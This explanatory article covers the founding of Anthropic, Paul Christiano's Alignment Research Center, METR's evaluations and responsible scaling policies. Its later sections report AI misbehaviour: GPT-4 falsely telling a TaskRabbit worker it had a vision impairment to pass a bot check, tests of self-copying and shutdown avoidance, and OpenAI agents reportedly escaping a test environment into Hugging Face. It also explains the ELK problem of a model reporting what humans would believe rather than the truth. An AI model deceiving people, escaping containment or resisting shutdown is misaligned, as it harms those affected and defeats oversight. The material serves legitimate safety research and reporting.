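# Leaving OpenAI to build elsewhere: the founding of Anthropic and Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center

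## Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. It is a frontier lab, meaning that it trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. Its founders came from a rival, OpenAI, where seven of them told their colleagues in December 2020 that they were resigning to start something new. Within weeks, Paul Christiano also left OpenAI and set up a small nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. At OpenAI he had worked on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

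The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people can respond to an organisation's decline. They can leave, which he calls exit, or try to change the organisation through complaint, argument or pressure, which he calls voice. Anthropic's founders used voice a great deal before they left OpenAI, and their complaints are the best guide to why they left.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2020

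Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, and to ensure that everyone benefited from it. They argued that a nonprofit could put humanity ahead of financial returns. Brockman tried and failed to recruit Dario Amodei, a Google researcher with a doctorate in biophysics, for the founding team. Amodei joined in mid-2016, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal report by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. His younger sister Daniela joined later from the payments company Stripe.

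In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter. Its most unusual passage is the merge-and-assist clause, which promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. OpenAI worried that laboratories in a close race during the final stage of development would have no time for precautions. If the trailing laboratory agreed in advance to stop competing and help, the leading one would be able to slow down.

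AGI was also going to be expensive, and in March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. One board member, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and Daniela Amodei's husband, had objected that the new structure severely undervalued the nonprofit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's account of this in The New Yorker from April 2026. According to notes from the time, Karnofsky voted no, a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might invite an investigation, and the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI told the two reporters that several employees remember him abstaining.

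Dario Amodei, who became OpenAI's best-known internal critic, had done as much as anyone to speed up its progress. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", which argued that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale and that larger models will be smarter. He then led the work on GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), models that learned to write by predicting text. His team also worked out "scaling laws", formulas for how performance improves with size, and helped develop a way of training models on human feedback to avoid harmful answers. The account of the essay comes from the journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book and published part of the result in The Atlantic in September 2026. 龙玥 summarises his article for a Chinese financial news site in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. According to Big Technology's *The making of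 Dario Amodei*, some in Silicon Valley still think of him first as the man who pioneered GPT-3.

### The quarrels, 2016 to 2020

Nearly everything public about the break came out in 2026, from the three sets of reporters just named. They had internal documents and interviews, but many of their sources are anonymous, and some of the most damaging scenes are based on Amodei's own notes.

The earliest disagreement on record came before Amodei joined OpenAI. In early 2016, Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky argued over what to tell the public about AI, in the San Francisco house that the Amodeis and Karnofsky shared. Brockman thought AI's makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming, while Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Hagey and Jin write that Brockman later came to see the core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic in that argument.

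In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee's contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the staff of about 60 lost their jobs, in a way Amodei thought needlessly cruel. That autumn an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI act as a coordinator, first among AI companies and then between them and the US government. The eventual goal was an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman thought OpenAI could use the idea to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought selling to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

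Staff called this the "countries plan", and accounts of it differ. Roose's sources (five, according to 龙's summary) describe an auction of rights to future AGI. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that states would eventually seize such a powerful technology anyway, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money. *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (IBTimes UK, 2026), which also follows The Atlantic, describes a plan for access to AGI that involved the US, China and Russia. Jack Clark, then the policy director, told The New Yorker that Brockman wanted to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma" in which no government could safely refuse to pay.

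An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration and had never considered selling AGI to any country. Brockman says he was not serious. But in December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives, warning that the plan would speed up an arms race, might lead to human rights abuses and would make OpenAI lose its moral legitimacy. The email suggests that the idea had some substance, though one alarmed reader's email doesn't show how far it had got. Farrow and Marantz, in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, add that executives raised the approach with at least one potential donor.

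The reporters also disagree on how the plan ended. According to 龙's summary of Roose, Microsoft's arrival made it unnecessary. Farrow and Marantz say the executives dropped it within weeks, after several employees talked about quitting. The second account fits the timeline better, since Microsoft didn't invest until 2019. It would also mean that internal objections, backed by a threat of resignation, worked in 2017.

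Musk left in early 2018 and Altman took over. Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the layoffs. Amodei agreed to stay if those two would not be in charge, and Altman promised they wouldn't be. During a meeting about who reported to whom, Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could remove Altman himself if they thought he was doing a bad job. All three men confirmed this pact to The New Yorker. Brockman called it informal, and Altman disputed that he had agreed to it in exchange for the top job.

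The next dispute was over OpenAI's charter. While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the charter's merge-and-assist clause at the top, and Altman accepted that demand. In June, with the deal about to close, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. OpenAI would most likely have honoured the clause by letting the leading project acquire it, but Microsoft could now refuse and had strong commercial reasons to do so. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. In the version that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and then made a colleague confirm it. Altman does not remember this.

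Roose seems to have heard something different. 龙 writes that Altman told Amodei Microsoft would not accept his term, and that Amodei suspected Altman had either given way to close the deal or never asked, and had then lied about it. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, drawing on the same Atlantic article in *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), says Altman promised to deal with it but failed to get it into the contract. The reports agree that Amodei asked for protection and did not get it, but disagree about what Altman told him, which is the part that bears on Altman's honesty.

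Other disputes had little to do with existential risk. When the researcher Alec Radford was laying the groundwork for the GPT models, Brockman wanted to join the project, but Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted him kept off it entirely. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than have Brockman on it. Her brother then told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, and Radford was mortified that his preferences were being used in the dispute. Dario Amodei also complained that Altman played down his role, and that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss a charter to which Amodei had contributed more. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to see Barack Obama without him. The next year he asked to be promoted to vice president. In a November 2019 email to the board, Altman promised him equal publicity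 with Brockman and Sutskever, and wrote that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

That peace lasted a few months. Altman then called both Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of plotting against him by prompting colleagues to complain to the board. He named a senior executive as his source. Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began to shout. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". By March 2020 relations were bad enough that he asked his executives to review one another. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power and creating bureaucracy to get her way, in a review that Altman read in advance and called "tough but fair". She answered it point by point, and the argument grew until Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

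They also fought that year over GPT-3, as OpenAI prepared to let outside customers use the model. Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved testers and received one, but later found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Clark blocked Altman's proposal to give early access to the rapper Kanye West, who had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award.

### The talks and the December meeting

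Amodei had been thinking about leaving for some time. According to 量子位, he told colleagues in a 2019 email that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could well override it. He considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked on the scaling laws with him, suggested that they take the safety-minded people and start their own company. In 2020 the group opened a private Slack channel called "BATNA", business-school shorthand for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

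Hagey and Jin report that Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and that Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Roose, in 龙's summary, gives a longer list of demands, including a veto for the safety team over new product releases. Amodei expected a refusal and hoped the demand would push Altman into a compromise, but OpenAI turned it down. Both accounts can be true, though Hagey and Jin's alone would suggest a dispute about reporting lines and personalities, and Roose's alone would suggest one about safety.

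The departing group hired lawyers, and Daniela Amodei led the negotiations, which insiders called "the Divorce". The group had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff, after which they could not approach anyone there for a year. They could take some internal research documents with them. Each side also promised not to disparage the other in public.

Amodei announced the resignations at an all-staff video meeting in December 2020. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat, and moments later OpenAI removed all seven from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts and remotely locked their laptops. A few hours later the seven held the new company's first meeting, with no computers, data or money, and drank a toast. They wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems, but somebody already owned the web address. The name came from a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which sparrows look for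 an owl to help them before working out how to control it.

The seven founders were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Clark, Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, McCandlish was another of the scaling-law researchers, and Olah studied the inner workings of neural networks. Benjamin Mann, also from the GPT-3 team, joined them and has the title of co-founder too. Hagey and Jin report that the Amodeis and nearly a dozen other employees left within weeks. In a public notice on 29 December, OpenAI thanked Dario Amodei for his work, wished the group well and predicted that their project would probably do less product development and more research.

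### What they meant to build

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that sorted AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal company was 75% public good and 25% market.

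Amodei's 2021 founding plan was for a laboratory of about 50 people. In it, he estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, ten times what Microsoft had given OpenAI. Fifty researchers would need that much only if they believed, as Amodei had since "Big Blob of Compute", that the behaviour worth studying appears only in very large models. To build such models, a laboratory would have to raise more from investors or customers than any philanthropist had yet provided, and the market quarter of the mixture was presumably there to help. Amodei still wanted commerce and scale, but under different management.

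### Safety, distrust, and power

Dario Amodei's own explanations have become blunter over the years. In March 2022 the Amodeis told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that Anthropic was a focused research bet by a small group who shared one view of AI and its safety, and they said little against OpenAI. In November 2024 Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left over the Microsoft deal or over commercialisation as such, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He objected to how OpenAI went about it, and thought it more productive to leave with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's vision. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that there was no point in arguing "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*. The promise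 not to disparage may account for some of the early mildness, so his silence about Altman in 2022 is weak evidence that trust was not yet the issue. By 2026 the two companies were fierce rivals heading for the stock market, and Anthropic's own staff spoke of a strategy of presenting it as the "healthy alternative", so he had a commercial reason to criticise OpenAI.

The 2024 denial is hard to reconcile with the scene over the merger provision, unless Amodei meant that he could accept Microsoft's money but not the way Altman had handled the terms. That reading fits the other evidence. Documents from 2017 and 2019 show concern about safety before there was any rival company to promote. Yet the published accounts describe no model that OpenAI released over Amodei's objection; the closest case is the longer list of GPT-3 testers. The worried staff won on several points. The countries plan was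 abandoned, and West never got his access. Amodei feared a later, larger decision with more money at stake, and how much he had to fear depended on whether OpenAI's leaders would keep their word.

Sutskever also came to distrust Altman, although he had opposed Amodei in the quarrels of 2017 and was never a close friend of his. By 2023 he had compiled some seventy pages of Slack messages to persuade the board that Altman should not run OpenAI. Amodei had written in his own notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Semafor, in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), describes the two men's memos together as an accumulation of alleged deceptions. Farrow and Marantz concede in their New Yorker article that neither set contains conclusive proof, and Mowshowitz, no admirer of Altman, finds the article mostly fair but written to make things look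 suspicious. Even so, two senior people from opposing camps reached the same judgement. Distrust also explains why no bargain was possible, which worry about safety alone does not. A veto or a charter clause works only if the person bound by it honours it, and Amodei had decided by 2020 that Altman would not.

People at OpenAI give a different account. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei would call a course of action the morally right thing to do, and that "because safety" became a way to win any argument, which greatly irritated everyone outside the safety group. Managers suspected him of using the word to gain power. In private, some OpenAI employees still call the siblings power-hungry and hypocritical. Hagey and Jin accept that safety mattered and add that power, credit and lasting resentment did too. The Decoder, in *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's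 tobacco industry approach*, summarizes their report as a timeline that starts with a conflict between caution and growth and becomes a struggle over responsibilities and recognition by 2018 and 2019.

Ambition and resentment explain much of the bitterness of the parting. Every condition that Amodei set for staying would have raised his own standing, and the proposed veto would have gone to a team he led. But these motives do less to explain why close to a dozen people left the laboratory that had just built GPT-3 for one that did not yet own a computer. Clark had his own reasons, having fought over West and seen the countries plan up close, and it was Kaplan who proposed a new company. Personal loyalty probably also played a part; colleagues called Amodei's circle "the pandas", after his fondness for the animal.

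## Why did Paul Christiano leave, and what did he build?

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, about a month after the Amodei group. His stated reason, that he wanted to do theory, was much milder than theirs. The nonprofit he founded has stayed tiny, but it produced one of the best-known outside testers of AI models. In September 2026, Christiano returned to OpenAI as a director of the foundation that controls it.

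### Four years at OpenAI

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, after a doctorate in learning theory at Berkeley, and later ran its language model alignment team. That year he led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), whose co-authors included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown. The paper deals with goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula. The researchers showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second program to predict those choices, then rewarded the first for behaviour that the second rated highly. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took only about five hours of human labour, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage. AI companies later used the same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

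Christiano (2021) announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, on 27 April 2021. He was its only researcher. He thought there was a good chance that the work would bring big improvements within a few years, and that the leading labs would adopt them.

Three days later, in an online *AMA* ("ask me anything"), someone asked Christiano why so many people had left OpenAI at once. He said he had left largely because of "my desire to work on more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment". He had always expected to go back to theory, and would probably have gone sooner if a colleague's exit hadn't left him managing the alignment team.

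The other departures influenced Christiano's decision to leave. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone, so he had less reason to stay. The reshuffle that followed also seemed a good time to hand over his team, though he said this might be a rationalisation. He declined to speak for anyone else.

Neither the announcement nor this answer contains a complaint against OpenAI, though Christiano did say it wasn't the best place for theoretical work. He still recommended it to people who wanted to align state-of-the-art models in practice, and said he was tentatively enthusiastic about his former team, by then led by Jan Leike. He thought AI might well go wrong simply because developers did a poor job at the critical moment, and that strong alignment teams inside the labs were the best protection against that. Departing employees are often polite, but Christiano did go on to do the theoretical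 work he said he wanted to do.

Asked how his research might turn out to have harmed the world, Christiano listed several ways, including that "alignment" techniques might hasten dangerous AI by making it useful enough to build and sell. RLHF fits that description well. He argued that he contributed a tiny share of the effort to advance AI and a much larger share of the effort to make it safe.

### The diamond and the camera

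ARC's first research problem was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report truthfully what it has worked out internally, even when people can't check the answer. ARC's main example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the doors, locks and robot arms while a camera films the diamond. Engineers train a model to predict what the camera will show after any series of actions. They then choose actions whose predicted video ends with the diamond in place.

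Suppose that one series of actions lets a thief take the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the lens. The predicted video still appears to show the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, a good enough model has to keep track of the thief and the photograph, because the footage depends on them. The model's internal calculations therefore include the information that the diamond is gone, but nobody would find this out by watching the video.

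Engineers could try to fix this by training an add-on, which ARC calls a reporter, to read those calculations and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases that people can judge and reward answers that match the human verdict. But two very different reporters would pass. One translates the model's internal picture into an honest answer. The other works out what a person looking at the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the tampering fools people.

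Adding harder cases to the training set may make things worse. If the judges are fooled too, they will mark "yes, it's there" as correct, and training will penalise the honest reporter. Christiano's 2017 method has the same weakness because it rewards whatever people rate highly.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does mostly theoretical work. It rejects a training method if its researchers can tell a plausible story about how the method would eventually fail, so it can dismiss most ideas without building anything. ARC concedes that this may rule out methods that would work in practice because of some structure that real models happen to have.

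ARC has not solved the problem. It now wants to explain, step by step, why a neural network behaves as it does. With the vault, such an explanation might show that the video normally looks right because a diamond is in front of the camera, but in the tampered case for some other reason. For now, ARC is working on a more modest goal. To find out how often a model solves a certain kind of maths problem, people have to run it many times and count, and ARC is trying to get better estimates by analysing the network itself.

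In the summer of 2026, Christiano announced in a post, *Returning to ARC*, that he was again ARC's executive director. In it, he estimates a 20–30% chance that today's methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the best single backup. That approach depends on two hypotheses. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for a behaviour isn't much harder than training a network to produce it.

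He is much less optimistic than he was in 2021, and gives ARC about a 10% chance overall of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is wrong, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

A reader objected that Christiano himself says today's systems are not aligned, so it makes little sense to say that current methods will probably keep working. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over, and that nobody has yet pushed existing methods to their limits. He conceded that this is one of the main arguments against a project like the Alignment Research Center (ARC). If existing methods could work and developers are just applying them badly, applying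 them better would do more good than new theory. The reader then questioned how much there was to push, since most alignment work in practice is ordinary reinforcement learning aimed at good behaviour. Whoever is right, ARC is still a small effort, with five full-time researchers including Christiano.

### ARC Evals and METR

ARC's other line of work had more immediate effect. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led a team there called ARC Evals, which tested other companies' models for dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team examined early versions of it and of Anthropic's Claude. It gave the models tools and tested whether they could act on their own to get money, copy themselves to other computers and avoid being shut down.

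Neither could do so reliably, although both managed some of the steps. In one exercise GPT-4, with help from a researcher, messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

According to OpenAI's own account of the tests, ARC did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks). A model that fails without such training might succeed with it, so the result was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

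The team separated from ARC in 2023 and took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR's *Paul Christiano* page lists him as a former adviser and board member who is no longer affiliated. METR doesn't sell models, so it has no product to protect, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. The developer also decides which version METR sees and which employees it may talk to.

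OpenAI's promises about third-party evaluation have become looser. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, compares two of the company's safety policies. The older one, still in force, commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations. In the newer one, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input.

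A dispute in October 2026 showed how fragile such access can be. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

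According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests, and their joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no specifics, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

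OpenAI had invited METR in, so contact with METR alone can hardly have been the offence. The dispute is over what the researchers could share and how. But an evaluator learns a lot from employees who are willing to talk, and the three researchers wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to talk. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed their letter to, among others, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano had joined a month earlier.

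### Back to OpenAI, by way of government

In 2023 Christiano became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group without shares in Anthropic that chooses some of the company's directors. He stepped down in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing advanced models. SiliconANGLE (2024) singled him out among the institute's new leaders as the one people had called a former "AI doomer". The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. He still advises it one day a week, but takes no part in model evaluations or anything concerning OpenAI.

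Published accounts of his current posts differ slightly. OpenAI's announcement identifies him only as ARC's founder, but ARC lists him as executive director, president and board member, which fits his own account of his return. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* puts him on the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, says he is a full member of its board and its Safety and Security Committee, and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

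On paper, the committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI accepted these powers in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as a condition of the state not objecting to its restructuring. In safety decisions, committee members may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee's power over releases comes close to the veto that Dario Amodei, by one account, asked for in 2020, except that it belongs to a group of directors, of whom Christiano is one.

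There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. But just before Christiano's appointment, the campaign Not For Private Gain wrote that it had found no public sign that this committee of part-time directors had its own staff, or that anyone had told it about the escapes from test environments that came before the Hugging Face break-in. The campaign also complained that Kolter was still the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, although OpenAI had until late October to name a second. Christiano appears to fill that place.

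Christiano's reasons for joining OpenAI's board were less flattering to the company than his reasons for leaving it had been. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it rose to the occasion. He described the move as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and asked people to judge every developer by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

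In that September statement he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. By 16 November he was telling Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that an AI takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He had warned in September that such figures were rough statements of belief, so the size of the increase means little, but he was clearly more worried.

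Speaking as a private citizen, he also told Patel that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his reasoning that if a lab with weak security later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He thought fixing security would take at least months, and admitted that few people share his view. The committee's remit covers safety and security in both developing and releasing models, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words, so it is unclear whether the committee could order such a halt.

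## Is founding a new institution exit or voice?

Leaving to start a rival is exit in Hirschman's sense, but it is also voice if the old organisation changes as a result. The best evidence of such influence is a type of safety policy that Christiano helped devise, Anthropic adopted first and OpenAI later adopted in its own form. Anthropic probably influenced its rivals' written policies, but it has had much less success in getting any company, including itself, to promise to stop when stopping would be expensive.

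### Hirschman on leaving

Hirschman started by asking why the Nigerian railways' service stayed bad even though lorries competed hard with them for freight. He concluded that the shippers who cared most about service had switched to lorries, which left few people to complain, while the government covered the railways' losses. He wrote that voice suffers badly when an organisation loses its most quality-conscious customers or its most valuable members.

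The possibility of leaving can also strengthen voice, because managers listen to valuable people who might go. The threat works best when it is believable and the person making it would rather stay. Once they leave, they can no longer use it. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reply to Hirschman, adds that leaders tend to respond when members can leave easily or can't leave at all, but less so when leaving is possible but difficult.

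Hirschman also considered harms that nobody can escape by leaving. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, and so has reason to keep opposing it from outside. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for fear of what it might build is in the same position. Hirschman thought some exits, such as the hippies', were so spectacular that they were "closer to voice" than those of earlier emigrants and pioneers. Anthropic's founders left quietly and promised not to disparage OpenAI, so any influence they had would have to come from what they built.

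### Why dissenters start competitors

Economists have found that people in Dario Amodei's position often start competitors. In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, Klepper and Thompson (2009) studied companies founded by employees of an existing firm in the same industry. In many innovative industries, these spinoffs make up a fifth or more of new entrants, and they outperform other start-ups. In the histories of leading car, semiconductor and laser companies, Klepper and Thompson repeatedly found quarrels among senior people over technology or management. Earlier theories held instead that employees left with a discovery they had kept to themselves, one their employer had little use for, or what they had learned about the business.

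Ransom Olds and the family that controlled his car company clashed over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects. The family forced him out in 1904, and he founded Reo. Two years later, his old firm's sales chief and chief engineer left after the family withdrew support for their new car at the last minute. In 1957, eight people left their firm after a disagreement and founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which later produced 24 spinoffs.

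In Klepper and Thompson's model, like-minded colleagues receive different evidence about what their firm should do, and sharing it brings their views closer together. But some managers judge new proposals poorly and give good ones too little weight. If people outside the firm can judge an idea better, and the idea is worth the cost of starting a company, the dissenters leave. Successful firms produce more and better spinoffs.

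Much of this fits Anthropic. OpenAI was a leader in its field, and the founders soon found an outsider who valued what they wanted to do. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led their first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. But in the model, colleagues believe one another, and Amodei had stopped believing Altman. The two sides also agreed about the technology, since both wanted to build larger AI models. Amodei's complaint about the charter is closer to another kind of spinoff that Thompson and Chen (2011) describe in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, one formed to continue old ideas that the parent is abandoning.

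### Did the threat to leave work?

The founders had an alternative ready when they negotiated in 2020, but OpenAI still refused their terms. A similar threat may have worked in 2017, when, by one account, talk of resignations ended the plan to sell AGI to governments. OpenAI's leaders gave up little by dropping a speculative way of raising money. But in 2020 Amodei was asking them to give up some of their authority, and they could run the company without the people threatening to leave.

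The most successful threat to leave OpenAI came three years later, and it helped Altman. On 17 November 2023 the board, which included Sutskever, dismissed him for not being "consistently candid". Microsoft offered jobs to any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might do so. OpenAI reinstated him within five days. Microsoft's offer had made it easy for almost the whole company to leave at once, which Amodei's group of a dozen could not have arranged.

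That weekend the board also approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. He declined. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had been unhappy with the idea, that other directors were more supportive, and that he didn't know which side had made the first contact. A merger would have given Amodei far more power over OpenAI than he had asked for in 2020, but most of the staff were ready to follow Altman to Microsoft, so he might have taken over a company with few employees left. There is a precedent in the car industry for returning to power through a new company. William Durant, ousted from General Motors, founded Chevrolet in 1911 and used its shares to regain control of GM five years later.

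### OpenAI's safety teams after 2021

OpenAI continued to do safety research after the founders left. In July 2023 Sutskever and Leike, who had taken over Christiano's old team, launched the Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team its promised share of computing power. Leike joined Anthropic that same month to do similar work, and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed in August. In October OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team,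 which had advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI.

Did the departures of 2020 cause this? They removed people who had fought Altman and Brockman and sometimes won. But OpenAI's critics made their boldest move, dismissing Altman, after those people had left. It failed because nearly all of the staff, which had grown much larger, wanted him back, and a dozen dissenters would not have changed that.

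Anthropic's existence may have done more damage to voice at OpenAI than the original departures did. Once it was hiring, an unhappy safety researcher at OpenAI could leave to do much the same job at a frontier lab with more sympathetic managers. Hirschman thought an easy exit discourages people from learning to use voice well. Leike is a weak example of this, since he had stayed for more than three years and left after losing the argument over resources. He was then able to continue the work at Anthropic.

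### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Anthropic's theory, called the race to the top, is that a safety-focused company can push its rivals to adopt better practices. The company adopts a safeguard that requires some sacrifice and tells the public. Customers, job applicants and officials can then ask why other companies don't do the same. Rivals copy the safeguard to avoid looking careless, and once several companies use it, lawmakers can more easily require it of everyone.

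Holden Karnofsky, who had objected to OpenAI's capped-profit structure while on its board, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says officials care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry. A company that already uses a practice can show them that it is feasible.

The main test of the theory is the responsible scaling policy, a developer's written rule for which safeguards it must have, given its models' dangerous capabilities. The idea came largely from Christiano's nonprofit. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), written when the team was still ARC Evals, credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanks Karnofsky for help with the framing.

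They wanted a developer to state which capabilities its current protections could not handle, how it would test for them, what it would do if it found them, and how outsiders could check. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users from getting that help or withhold the model even from its own staff. It would also have to protect the model from theft. If it couldn't, it would have to stop developing further models with such abilities until its security improved.

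Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation appeared. Its announcement said ARC's framework had "inspired our approach". The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic would stop scaling or delay release if its ability to build larger models outran its ability to meet the safety rules.

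### Imitation, coincidence and public pressure

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic (2026) takes credit for encouraging them and says both companies acted "within a few months", although DeepMind took eight months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks and says many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

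Some of the resemblance between OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's may come from METR, which was discussing the idea with several parties and whose team had already tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. Karnofsky was also helping METR pitch the idea in 2023. OpenAI could therefore have arrived at a similar policy without looking at Anthropic's.

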